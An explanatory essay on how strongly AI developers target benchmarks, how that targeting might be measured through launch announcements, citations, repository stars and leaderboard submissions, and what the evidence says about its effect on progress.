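# How strongly AI developers target a benchmark: measuring it and estimating its effect on progress

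## What targeting a benchmark means and what its effect would be

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, so that anyone can compare different models by their scores. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions at roughly college level, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Developers watch these scores and work to raise them. Some people who worry about the risks of AI think this makes publishing a benchmark harmful in itself, because it gives developers a target and so leads them to build the ability it measures sooner. Testing that idea requires measuring how hard developers work on each benchmark and comparing that effort with how fast scores rise.

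Grading can be more involved than checking a letter. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the text of a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests, one that fails until the bug is gone and another that checks that nothing else broke. The model has no access to the tests and gets credit for a problem only if its code passes all of them.

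Scores also depend on the setup around the model. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, lists differences in prompts, in the service that supplies the model, and in the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through many steps. Scaffolds greatly affect scores on multi-step tasks, especially for weaker models, so two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

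People outside the laboratories also use the scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says they appear in press releases and regulatory filings, and Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes chief executives reciting their company's MMLU result to shareholders. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, says in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that when a new model comes out, people want a quick way to tell whether it beats the others. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats the description of benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, since researchers win acceptance for a new method largely by beating the best earlier score.

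### The claim that benchmarks speed progress

People who welcome this effect and people who fear it describe it similarly. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of MMLU, and Thomas Woodside write in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* that "metrics drive the [machine learning] field", and they advise researchers who want to popularize a new subfield to build a benchmark for it. Hardt points to the 2010s, when companies competed fiercely on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and image recognition improved enormously. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI systems may still be unable to learn continually over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it. These readings of history are plausible, but we can't observe how image recognition would have progressed without ImageNet, and Hardt calls the success of benchmarks an observation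 made in hindsight.

People who fear that benchmarks speed up AI development, many of whom write on the Effective Altruism Forum, have tried to explain how this would happen. In a post there, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" is expected value), Guthmann (2026) listed faster AI development among the downsides of benchmarking. Nick Laing replied that benchmarks probably speed development slightly, because they give companies clear targets and a top place to compete for, provide better tools for measuring progress, and attract investment. Michael Dickens called acceleration by far the biggest downside and gave two of the same reasons, that benchmarks attract investment and help developers learn how to build stronger systems.

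A benchmark can also affect progress in a less obvious way, by helping developers measure which changes to a training recipe worked. A developer may try fifty changes, and many will help only a little. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore tell benchmark builders to include enough test items to detect a 1% improvement, usually at least a few thousand.

The best worked example of a benchmark's effect on investment is a graph by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It shows the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human would need for them. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, quotes two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia who in January 2026 singled out this trend as the exponential curve to bet on. The post compares the trend to Moore's law, the long-running forecast of progress in computer chips. Gordon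 Moore came to see that forecast as self-fulfilling, because each company feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with the curve.

A reader objected that METR published the graph only in March 2025, after several of the models on it had come out, and that capability depends on computing power and data, whatever anyone believes about a trend. The date is a good answer to any claim about those earlier models, but the post's argument is about investment after March 2025. However, investors may cite a chart to support a decision they have already made, and the post has no evidence of how much anyone would have invested without the graph.

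Paul Christiano makes the fullest argument that the effect is small. He had a stake in the answer, since he then headed the organisation that housed METR's forerunner. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) accepts that public evaluations can attract money and help researchers work more effectively. But it argues that the people advancing AI fastest learn the least from a public test, because they already know what their models can do. They had also begun to run into diminishing returns, with chips and trained scientists in short supply, and money spent early makes later growth harder. For work on AI agents, Christiano guessed that a day gained now would mean half a day lost later. Progress up to then had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, which did not depend much on detailed knowledge of what models could do. Christiano's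 "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

The point about scale may be the most outdated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that more and better training data probably explains part of the recent gains, and that companies may acquire such data one domain at a time. If they do, a benchmark that directs them to a domain could matter more than it did in 2023.

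Before offering grants for better measurement of language models, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy told 47 senior people in AI safety that the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner, and asked whether it was still worth doing. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports that 30 people answered. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. They judged whether the benefits outweighed the harm, so their answers don't provide an estimate of the acceleration.

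Models have also improved without a public benchmark to target. They have improved at Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers probably never trained them on that game. Adamczewski reports that, before the release of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, models could already do many of its early tasks. Developers were aiming at coding in general, so this example shows only that progress did not depend on that particular benchmark.

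Nobody in these exchanges measured a speed-up.

### How a developer targets a benchmark

*Targeting* means any work a developer does to raise a model's score on a particular benchmark. The most direct way is to train the model on the test items, which researchers agree breaks the rules.

A developer can also train on tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's, for example by mixing question-and-answer data into a model's early training or rewriting ordinary text to look more like the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Keeping such tasks separate from the test items takes some care. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from twelve groups of benchmarks, looking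 for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that matched in meaning.

Practice of this sort can raise scores a lot. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the scores of 56 models, adjusting for the amount of computing used to train them. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a point, which is too small to tell from zero. The newer models seem to have done better mostly because they had more practice. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, because the newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU.

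Scores can guide development even when the training data contains nothing like the test. A developer trains several versions of a model, for example on different mixtures of web text and code, tests each one and continues with the highest scorer. Repeating this process is called hill-climbing. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 (Google and Meta) chose their data mixtures through extensive trials of this kind.

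The least direct way to target a benchmark is through decisions about staff and money. For example, a company might move fifty engineers to coding because it trails on coding benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may concentrate their smaller resources on a few central domains. Such a shift is targeting only if a benchmark prompted it. A company could make the same shift without considering benchmarks, because it hopes to sell coding tools, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

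Contamination can raise a benchmark score much as targeting does, but without anyone intending it. Developers collect training text in bulk, and that text can include test items and their answers. SWE-bench Verified is a clear example, because its problems come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI got each of three models from three companies to reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the problem text, and the model's written reasoning included that parameter as a detail from the software's later history. Contamination is also hard to separate from targeting, because a benchmark that developers care about is probably also one that people discuss and copy across the web.

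### Score, ability and diverted effort

Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy in the 1970s, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For benchmarks, this means that work to raise the score may do little to improve the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Hardt compares the problem to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed beats a better one who did not. The *score effect* of targeting is how much it raises the benchmark's score. The *ability effect* is how much it raises the ability that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, including on tasks outside the benchmark.

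The gap between the two effects varies. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement at real software work. Gains on ImageNet carried over better. Hardt recounts that, after years of competition on ImageNet, researchers trained the leading model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built to resemble ImageNet only in size, and the designs ranked in the same order. The improvement was therefore real, but accuracy figures generally do not carry over between datasets as these rankings did, so its size on ImageNet is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

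Checking a second benchmark for the same ability may not be a reliable way to see the ability effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, 2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, the rankings from two benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no more closely than the rankings from two with different labels. A gain on another reasoning benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of a gain in reasoning in particular.

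Even a real gain in ability may not speed up progress overall, because it takes engineers and computing time away from other work, which then slows down. Suppose a company works on two skills, repairing spreadsheets and reading contracts, and someone publishes a spreadsheet benchmark called SheetTest. The company starts the year with a score of 40 on everything.

| | Start of year | End of year without targeting | End of year with targeting |
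|---|---|---|---|
| SheetTest | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Other spreadsheet tasks | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| Contract tasks | 40 | 50 | 44 |

With targeting, the SheetTest score rises by 30 points, but 10 of those would have come anyway, so the score effect is 20. The company ends up 6 points higher on spreadsheet tasks outside the benchmark than it otherwise would have, so the ability effect is 6. The other 14 points of the score effect reflect skill only at SheetTest. Contract reading finishes 6 points lower than it would have. If the two skills count equally, total progress is the same as it would have been without targeting. Had the company hired new engineers and left the contract team unchanged, contract reading might have reached 50 too, and overall progress would have been faster.

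A gain in one skill can be worrying even if it comes from diverting effort from others. If the targeted skill were automating AI research, for example, people worried about that skill would care about its 6-point gain regardless of how performance on contracts changed.

### Why measure the amount of targeting

Nobody can observe the middle column of that table once the targeting has happened, so a study has to use a substitute for it. The simplest option is to compare progress before and after a benchmark's release, but almost any benchmark will show improvement after that date whether or not the release had any effect. Epoch AI finds that scores tend to rise together, even on benchmarks for quite different subjects.

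Release is also a yes-or-no event, so it doesn't distinguish the benchmarks developers target from the many that go unused. Hendrycks and Woodside explain that attention is uneven because a single fault, such as awkward software or a high cost per test, can leave a benchmark with no influence, while popular benchmarks attract still more use. If ten benchmarks appear, developers ignore nine, and targeting adds 20 points to the score on the tenth, the average effect of release is 2 points, which a study of release dates could easily miss.

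One way to estimate the effect of targeting is a *dose-response comparison*, which medical researchers use to check whether more of a treatment goes with more of the outcome. Here the dose is *targeting intensity*, the amount of targeting a benchmark receives in a given period, from one developer or from all of them. If targeting raises scores, they should rise faster on heavily targeted benchmarks than on neglected ones of similar difficulty, while general improvement in models raises both. This pattern alone would not prove that targeting raises scores, because developers may turn to a benchmark when models are already improving on it. Outsiders also cannot see targeting intensity, so they have to rely on an imperfect proxy, such as how often companies cite a benchmark when they announce a model.

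## Counting benchmarks in model launch announcements

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a blog post or press release with a *launch table*, the benchmark scores it chose to highlight. Launch tables are public, dated and written by the developers themselves, so the number of tables that include a benchmark is a natural proxy for how strongly developers target it. A developer that features a coding benchmark in every announcement probably works harder on it than on one it never mentions. But companies choose which scores to feature after training, when they already know the results, and they choose partly to sell the model.

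*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts the benchmarks in launch announcements from 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks and 139 model releases from 11 developers.

### How the researchers counted

The researchers picked developers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and from the list of notable models in Stanford's AI Index. Seven of the developers are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each release, the researchers read the main announcement and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned, merging different names for the same test. In the analysis, they treated all sizes of a model as one release, because some developers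 publish many sizes and others only one.

Of the 139 releases, 27 highlighted no benchmark. The percentages in the paper fit a total of 94 releases, probably the number left after the researchers merged different sizes of the same model and excluded announcements without benchmarks.

The researchers wanted to study how companies advertise to the public, so they sensibly left out research papers, technical documentation and model cards, which give details of a model's testing and safety. But this makes the count less useful for measuring targeting. For example, no benchmark in the dataset tests for social bias or for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Developers usually put such results in model cards, so a benchmark can have a count of zero even if developers work on it a great deal.

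### A few shared benchmarks and many used once

Developers highlight very few of the same benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, which appeared in 44 of the 94 analysed releases (46.8%). The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% of releases, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

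A dose-response comparison needs benchmarks that received very different amounts of targeting, and these counts vary a lot. But most are so low that one decision by a marketing team could double them. The dataset also contains only benchmarks that somebody highlighted, so a researcher would have to find truly neglected ones elsewhere.

Benchmarks are hard to count by ability because developers describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Baack and colleagues therefore sorted benchmarks by what their makers intended to measure. Under this classification, announcements featured mathematics, coding and general reasoning less as 2025 went on, and tests of AI agents more.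 Developers may have shifted their effort towards agents, or they may have had little improvement left to show on the older tests.

### The popularity score

Some developers release far more models than others, so a plain count of releases would favour the benchmarks those developers highlight. To correct for this, the researchers ranked benchmarks by a popularity score, the square root of (number of developers highlighting the benchmark × number of releases highlighting it). A benchmark that two developers highlight across 32 releases scores √(2 × 32) = 8, the same as one that eight developers highlight in one release each, √(8 × 8).

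The score also equals the number of developers times the square root of the average number of mentions per developer, which gives 2 × √16 and 8 × √1 in these examples. This form makes the assumption easier to see, because doubling the number of developers at the same average doubles the score, while doubling the mentions from the same developers raises it by only about 40%.

That is reasonable for popularity, since the researchers wanted to find benchmarks the whole industry had adopted. It is harder to justify for targeting. Two developers that feature a benchmark in 16 releases each may have people working on it all year, while eight that mention it once may just have run the test and copied in the result. On the other hand, eight developers might find more ways to raise a score than two would. The score also gives the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, the same weight as Google, and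 doesn't adjust for how long a benchmark has existed. A study of targeting could instead measure the number of developers and the mentions per developer separately, and check which is associated with faster progress.

### Differences between groups of developers

The ranks below come from the same popularity score, calculated within each group. Closed models, unlike open-weight ones, are available only through their developer.

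| Benchmark | What it contains | Western | Chinese | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding problems | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
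| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes in real software | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| MMLU | College-level questions | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

These ranks don't establish that Chinese developers target LiveCodeBench while Western developers target GPQA Diamond. The Chinese developers release mostly open-weight models, so comparisons by nationality and by openness overlap and can't show which matters more. Some gaps may also have nothing to do with effort. For example, a developer of text-only models will never report MMMU, which requires image input.

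MMLU's rank of 35th among closed models probably reflects its age. The best models had scored above 90% and could hardly improve, so their developers had little reason to report it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, have no published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. It adds that developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. A benchmark with a low count may therefore be one that developers targeted heavily for years and then dropped.

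### Benchmarks that developers build themselves

Developers built or helped build 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them to evaluate their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. The practice seems to be growing, since 19 of the 36 came out in 2025.

A company that builds a benchmark probably cares about the ability it measures, so a mention of its own benchmark might reflect more targeting than a mention of someone else's. It might also reflect less, since a company can build a benchmark to show off an ability it has already noticed in its new model. The popularity score will usually rank companies' own benchmarks low, because rivals have little reason to report them, although OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified ranks seventh overall.

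A developer can also pay for a benchmark that someone else builds. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, and used it to advertise its o3 model in late 2024. The two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until then, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A count based on who wrote the benchmark would miss this connection.

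### What developers choose to show

If a company chooses which scores to publish after training, it can create a link between mentions and progress even where targeting had no effect. Suppose a company tests a new model on 30 benchmarks, none of which it targeted, and scores rise by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If its launch table includes only the ten largest gains, those ten scores will have risen by about 15 points on average and the other twenty by about 7. A researcher who used the table to measure targeting would find that "targeted" benchmarks improved about twice as much as the others.

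Companies seem to choose this way. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) found that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present Claude 3. Chan suspected that GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing four, but the post doesn't give enough information to confirm this. OpenAI also reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, which it got by having the model reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the method used for the rival models in the same comparison.

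Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the benchmark results for Llama 4, released in 2025, were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Picking a model version to suit each test is a form of targeting, but a count of launch mentions gives each of those benchmarks one mention, the same as a benchmark that Meta ran without targeting it.

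The bias in launch tables seems to come mainly from which results companies show, rather than from false scores. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the model's published GPQA Diamond score with its own result. No difference was statistically significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's, by at most 2.8 points. The check covers only one benchmark, and its margin of error of several points could hide a small exaggeration.

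A launch table also mixes engineering priorities with marketing. Developers do use benchmarks as working tools. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), practitioners said that scores helped them decide whether to change a model or keep developing it, and that they were more likely to rule a model out for a bad score than to qualify it for a good one. But the benchmarks engineers check every day may not be the ones in the announcement. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standardised measurements. Their evidence is that developers choose and label benchmarks inconsistently in public posts. It does not show what developers worked on internally, which could have been much more consistent.

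### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that about 29% had answers directly contradicted by published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human reviewers with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

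More than 60% of HLE's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the review. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity. The review didn't end HLE's popularity, but it may have slowed the growth in mentions. Even if mentions had been spread evenly from HLE's release to the end of the year, nearly half would have come after the review, and a successful new benchmark would normally be mentioned more often as it became better known.

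HLE's makers dispute the size of the problem. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium acknowledge that they had not expected reviewers to verify every solution in full. Their audit found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at about 18%. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate, when they counted a question as faulty after a single reviewer objected. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one expert may not know of, say, a decades-old paper that confirms an answer.

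Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, organised its own audit. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. On questions where the problem or answer had changed, the models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Across the full benchmark, scores rose by 7 to 10 points. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the auditors used leading models' answers to help find suspect questions, which could favour corrections that agree with the models.

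Developers can target a benchmark despite its flaws, so mentions of HLE can still track the work they did on it. These errors do weaken the link between HLE's score and the ability it is meant to measure, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Developers' continued use of HLE also suggests that they choose benchmarks partly because readers recognise the name. A benchmark can therefore appear regularly in launch tables without anyone doing much extra work on it. Conversely, Alibaba's audit took a great deal of work on a benchmark but adds nothing to a launch count.

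### Better ways to count

Researchers have tried simpler counts, with limited success. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treated a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading developer had ever published a score on it. It then estimated models' general capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and from ten others, to test whether the first set made models look better, and found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence against targeting, because the comparison used few benchmarks and its rule treats a benchmark that appeared in one announcement the same as a frequently reported one such as AIME 2025.

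A count could give more weight to prominent benchmarks, since one in the opening chart of an announcement probably matters more to the company than one in the thirtieth row of a table. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used prominence to choose which benchmarks to audit. It took only those that appeared in the headline tables of at least two of five release reports, including the reports for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The rationale was that a benchmark several developers chose independently must be important evidence of capability. The choices may not be very independent, though, because a company that wants to compare its model with a rival's has to report the tests the rival used. Weighting by prominence also makes the count depend more on marketing decisions, so a researcher should check whether the results hold without the weighting.

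Another option is to record when each developer first mentions a benchmark. From then on, the company and its rivals have a public score to beat. This date also stays the same if developers stop mentioning the benchmark as it ages, which avoids the problem with MMLU. It is still a late signal, because the company may have been working on the benchmark for months and waited for a good score before mentioning it.

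The most useful change would be to count only announcements that came before the progress being measured. For example, a researcher could count mentions from January to June 2025 and compare them with score gains from July to December. Gains in the second half of the year could not have caused mentions in the first half. The scores would have to come from an independent evaluator that tests every model on every benchmark, including the ones its developer left out. The researcher might have to wait for these scores, since *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that most scores for leading models come from the developers and that independent checks arrive weeks or months later. Even then, developers might mention a benchmark because models were already improving quickly on it in the spring, and whatever caused that improvement might continue into the autumn. The researcher would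 therefore have to compare benchmarks whose scores had been rising at similar rates beforehand.

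## Citations, repository stars and leaderboard submissions

As an alternative to launch tables, researchers can count citations of the paper that introduced a benchmark, stars (bookmarks) on its code repository, and submissions to its leaderboard. These counts avoid the main bias in launch tables, which is that marketing departments can choose what to include after seeing a model's scores. But most of the people who cite, star or submit to a benchmark don't work for a leading AI developer, so the counts are less direct evidence of developers' decisions to target it.

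### What a citation or a star records

A paper that cites a benchmark may report a year of work on beating the best score, or may only mention the benchmark in a survey of earlier work. To find out which is more common, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, picked 20 datasets at random and read 365 of the papers that cited them. Only a small fraction gave any result on the benchmark, and 14 (3.8%) reported a new best score. Most of these papers therefore discussed a benchmark without trying to beat its best score.

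Citations also arrive late. A developer that starts targeting a benchmark in January may not publish a paper until autumn, if at all.

A star on GitHub, the site where most AI researchers share code, records that a user bookmarked a project. Stars arrive quickly, but they seem to follow publicity. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked at 12 benchmarks whose code was public before their papers came out. For 11 of them, stars surged when the paper appeared.

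### What predicts citations of safety benchmarks

Chu and colleagues used citations and stars because nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks people run. They studied all 31 language model safety benchmarks they could find from the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen test for hallucination (made-up facts), twelve for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and six for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input). For comparison, they collected 382 papers that covered the same topics but did not introduce a benchmark.

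They measured adoption in five ways: total citations, citations per day since release, total stars, stars per day, and the number of scientific fields the citing papers came from. These amount to about two measures, because the three based on citations ranked the benchmarks almost identically. The rank correlation between citations per day and stars per day was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If the two were equally good measures of one underlying thing, with unrelated errors, each would correlate with it at about 0.69, since 0.69 × 0.69 is roughly 0.47. That underlying thing could be how famous a benchmark is rather than how hard developers work on it.

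Having a well-known author was the best predictor of citations. The highest h-index among a paper's authors had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its citations per day. (Someone with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) Benchmarks with code that ran as supplied got significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code, while benchmarks whose code needed repairs had no clear advantage. Code quality, as rated by standard software tools, made no detectable difference.

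The evidence on institutions is weak. Benchmarks with a company among their authors did about as well as the others. In an exploratory regression, benchmarks from more institutions had more citations, and the institutions' positions in university rankings made no clear difference. But the regression fitted eight predictors to only 31 benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues warn that its results are unstable. Its estimates even suggested that a highly cited author reduces citations, probably because that measure overlaps so much with the h-index.

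The link between citations and authors' prominence makes citations a less reliable measure of targeting. If academics cite a benchmark because a famous person made it, its citation count will be high even if no developer works on it. A researcher could compare only benchmarks with similarly prominent authors, but if developers also pay more attention to benchmarks by famous people, this would remove some of the real differences in targeting.

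Citations may not be independent of launch announcements either. Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 safety researchers and asked what else affects a benchmark's visibility. Four answered that blog posts from major laboratories, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can affect it substantially. If they are right, a benchmark that appears in a launch table will later gain citations, so agreement between citation counts and launch-table counts would be weak evidence that either one measures targeting.

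### Concentration of attention

Many benchmarks get little use. Ott and colleagues gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates. Use was uneven even among those 1,935. Of the language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined.

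A dose-response comparison needs neglected benchmarks like these, but a benchmark that nobody uses has no scores to measure progress with. A researcher would have to run old and new models on these benchmarks, which is expensive and sometimes impossible because companies withdraw old models.

Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular ones came with their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did. Leaderboards may attract users, or teams that have the resources to run a leaderboard may also build better datasets.

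Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, asked which institutions have the most influence over how people test language models. They started from a public registry of 248 benchmarks, kept by the company Evidently AI, and found 134 that met their conditions on openness. They gave each benchmark a score:

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

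The logarithm shrinks large differences, so 10,000 citations add only about twice as much to a benchmark's score as 100 do. The researchers then split each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions. Of 424 institutions, the top one held about 31% of the total and the top three held nearly half.

Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with these. They give a Gini coefficient of 0.89 (0 means equal shares, 1 means one institution has everything), but their table of robustness checks starts from 0.675. Their concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.042, although a 31% share alone would contribute 0.096. They also asked a language model to name each author's employer and did not merge different names for the same institution. Influence is probably concentrated, but exactly how much is uncertain.

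This is also concentration among the institutions that make benchmarks, which differs from concentration in what developers target. Even the ranking of benchmarks may be a poor guide to which ones are used. Cebrian and colleagues compared their top 20 with the core tests in HELM, a suite that Stanford researchers run on many models, and found that only MMLU, GSM8K and MATH were in both. Two of their leading benchmarks were on Hugging Face's original Open LLM Leaderboard, and none were on its updated version. They attribute the mismatch to different aims, since such suites try to cover many abilities while citations and stars follow current interest.

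A benchmark can also become more popular because it is already popular. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a series of evaluators who each either published a new benchmark or chose an existing one, strongly preferring those that others had already used. When new benchmarks almost never appeared, one benchmark ended up with nearly all the use, even if evaluators tried to avoid overused tests. A small, continuing supply of new benchmarks was enough to prevent this. The researchers chose the strength of the preference, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how much of any real benchmark's popularity arose this way. It shows how two equally useful benchmarks could end up with very different counts.

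### Papers with Code

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and ranked published results on each benchmark. Its records were a more direct measure of targeting than citations are, because somebody had to run the benchmark to get a result. But they estimated from their sample of citing papers that the site included only about a third of the papers that set new best scores. That estimate rests on 14 papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

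Meta, the owner of Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota offers itself as a replacement, so it has an interest in stressing the loss. Coursera notes in a guide to alternatives that the old data is still publicly available, so researchers can still study earlier years.

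An engineer at Hugging Face has since begun to rebuild the site, using AI agents to extract results from papers. The first papers added were prominent ones already known to have the best results. A collection built this way will miss developers who worked hard on a benchmark and did badly, whose results are needed to find out whether targeting works.

Anyone who joins the old records to newer ones will also have to avoid mistaking missing data for lost interest. Ott and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale. The number of benchmarks that seemed abandoned was highest for 2021, partly, they thought, because their data ended in mid-2022, before some later results could appear.

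### Who submits to leaderboards

The best evidence on leaderboard submissions comes from SWE-bench, the set of software bugs from which OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified. Anyone can submit a result by proposing a change to the project's public files. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) traced who had submitted results by September 18, 2025, and found 133 entries for Verified and 79 for Lite, a selection of 300 problems that is easier to run. An earlier study, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), counted 178 entries across the two.

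Of the 77 submitters, 45 were companies, and 24 of those had fewer than 50 employees. Many sold coding tools built on someone else's model. The highest score on Verified, 76.8%, came from EPAM, a software services company whose agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic's own best entry scored 73.2%.

EPAM's entry shows that EPAM worked on the benchmark. Anthropic may have trained Claude on similar problems, but the entry isn't evidence of that, because EPAM could have submitted its tool either way. A researcher who grouped entries by model would count EPAM's work as Anthropic's. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model in ten of the Verified entries, so the error could be large. Outsiders can also raise the best score by improving the scaffold without changing the model. That increase is an effect of targeting, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic built a more capable model because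 the benchmark existed.

The number of entries can also rise without anyone trying to win. Three academic institutions made 39 of the 133 entries on Verified. Several of the weaker entries from August 2025 came from one simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, which its makers ran with different models. Those runs help people compare models, but they don't target the benchmark. Counting distinct systems, of which Verified had 59, would reduce the problem.

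A researcher checking whether submissions came before progress would also have to correct some of the submission dates. OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, but some entries on the Verified leaderboard have earlier dates. OpenAI had tested several existing tools on the new benchmark, and the leaderboard lists those results under the dates of the tools' entries on Lite.

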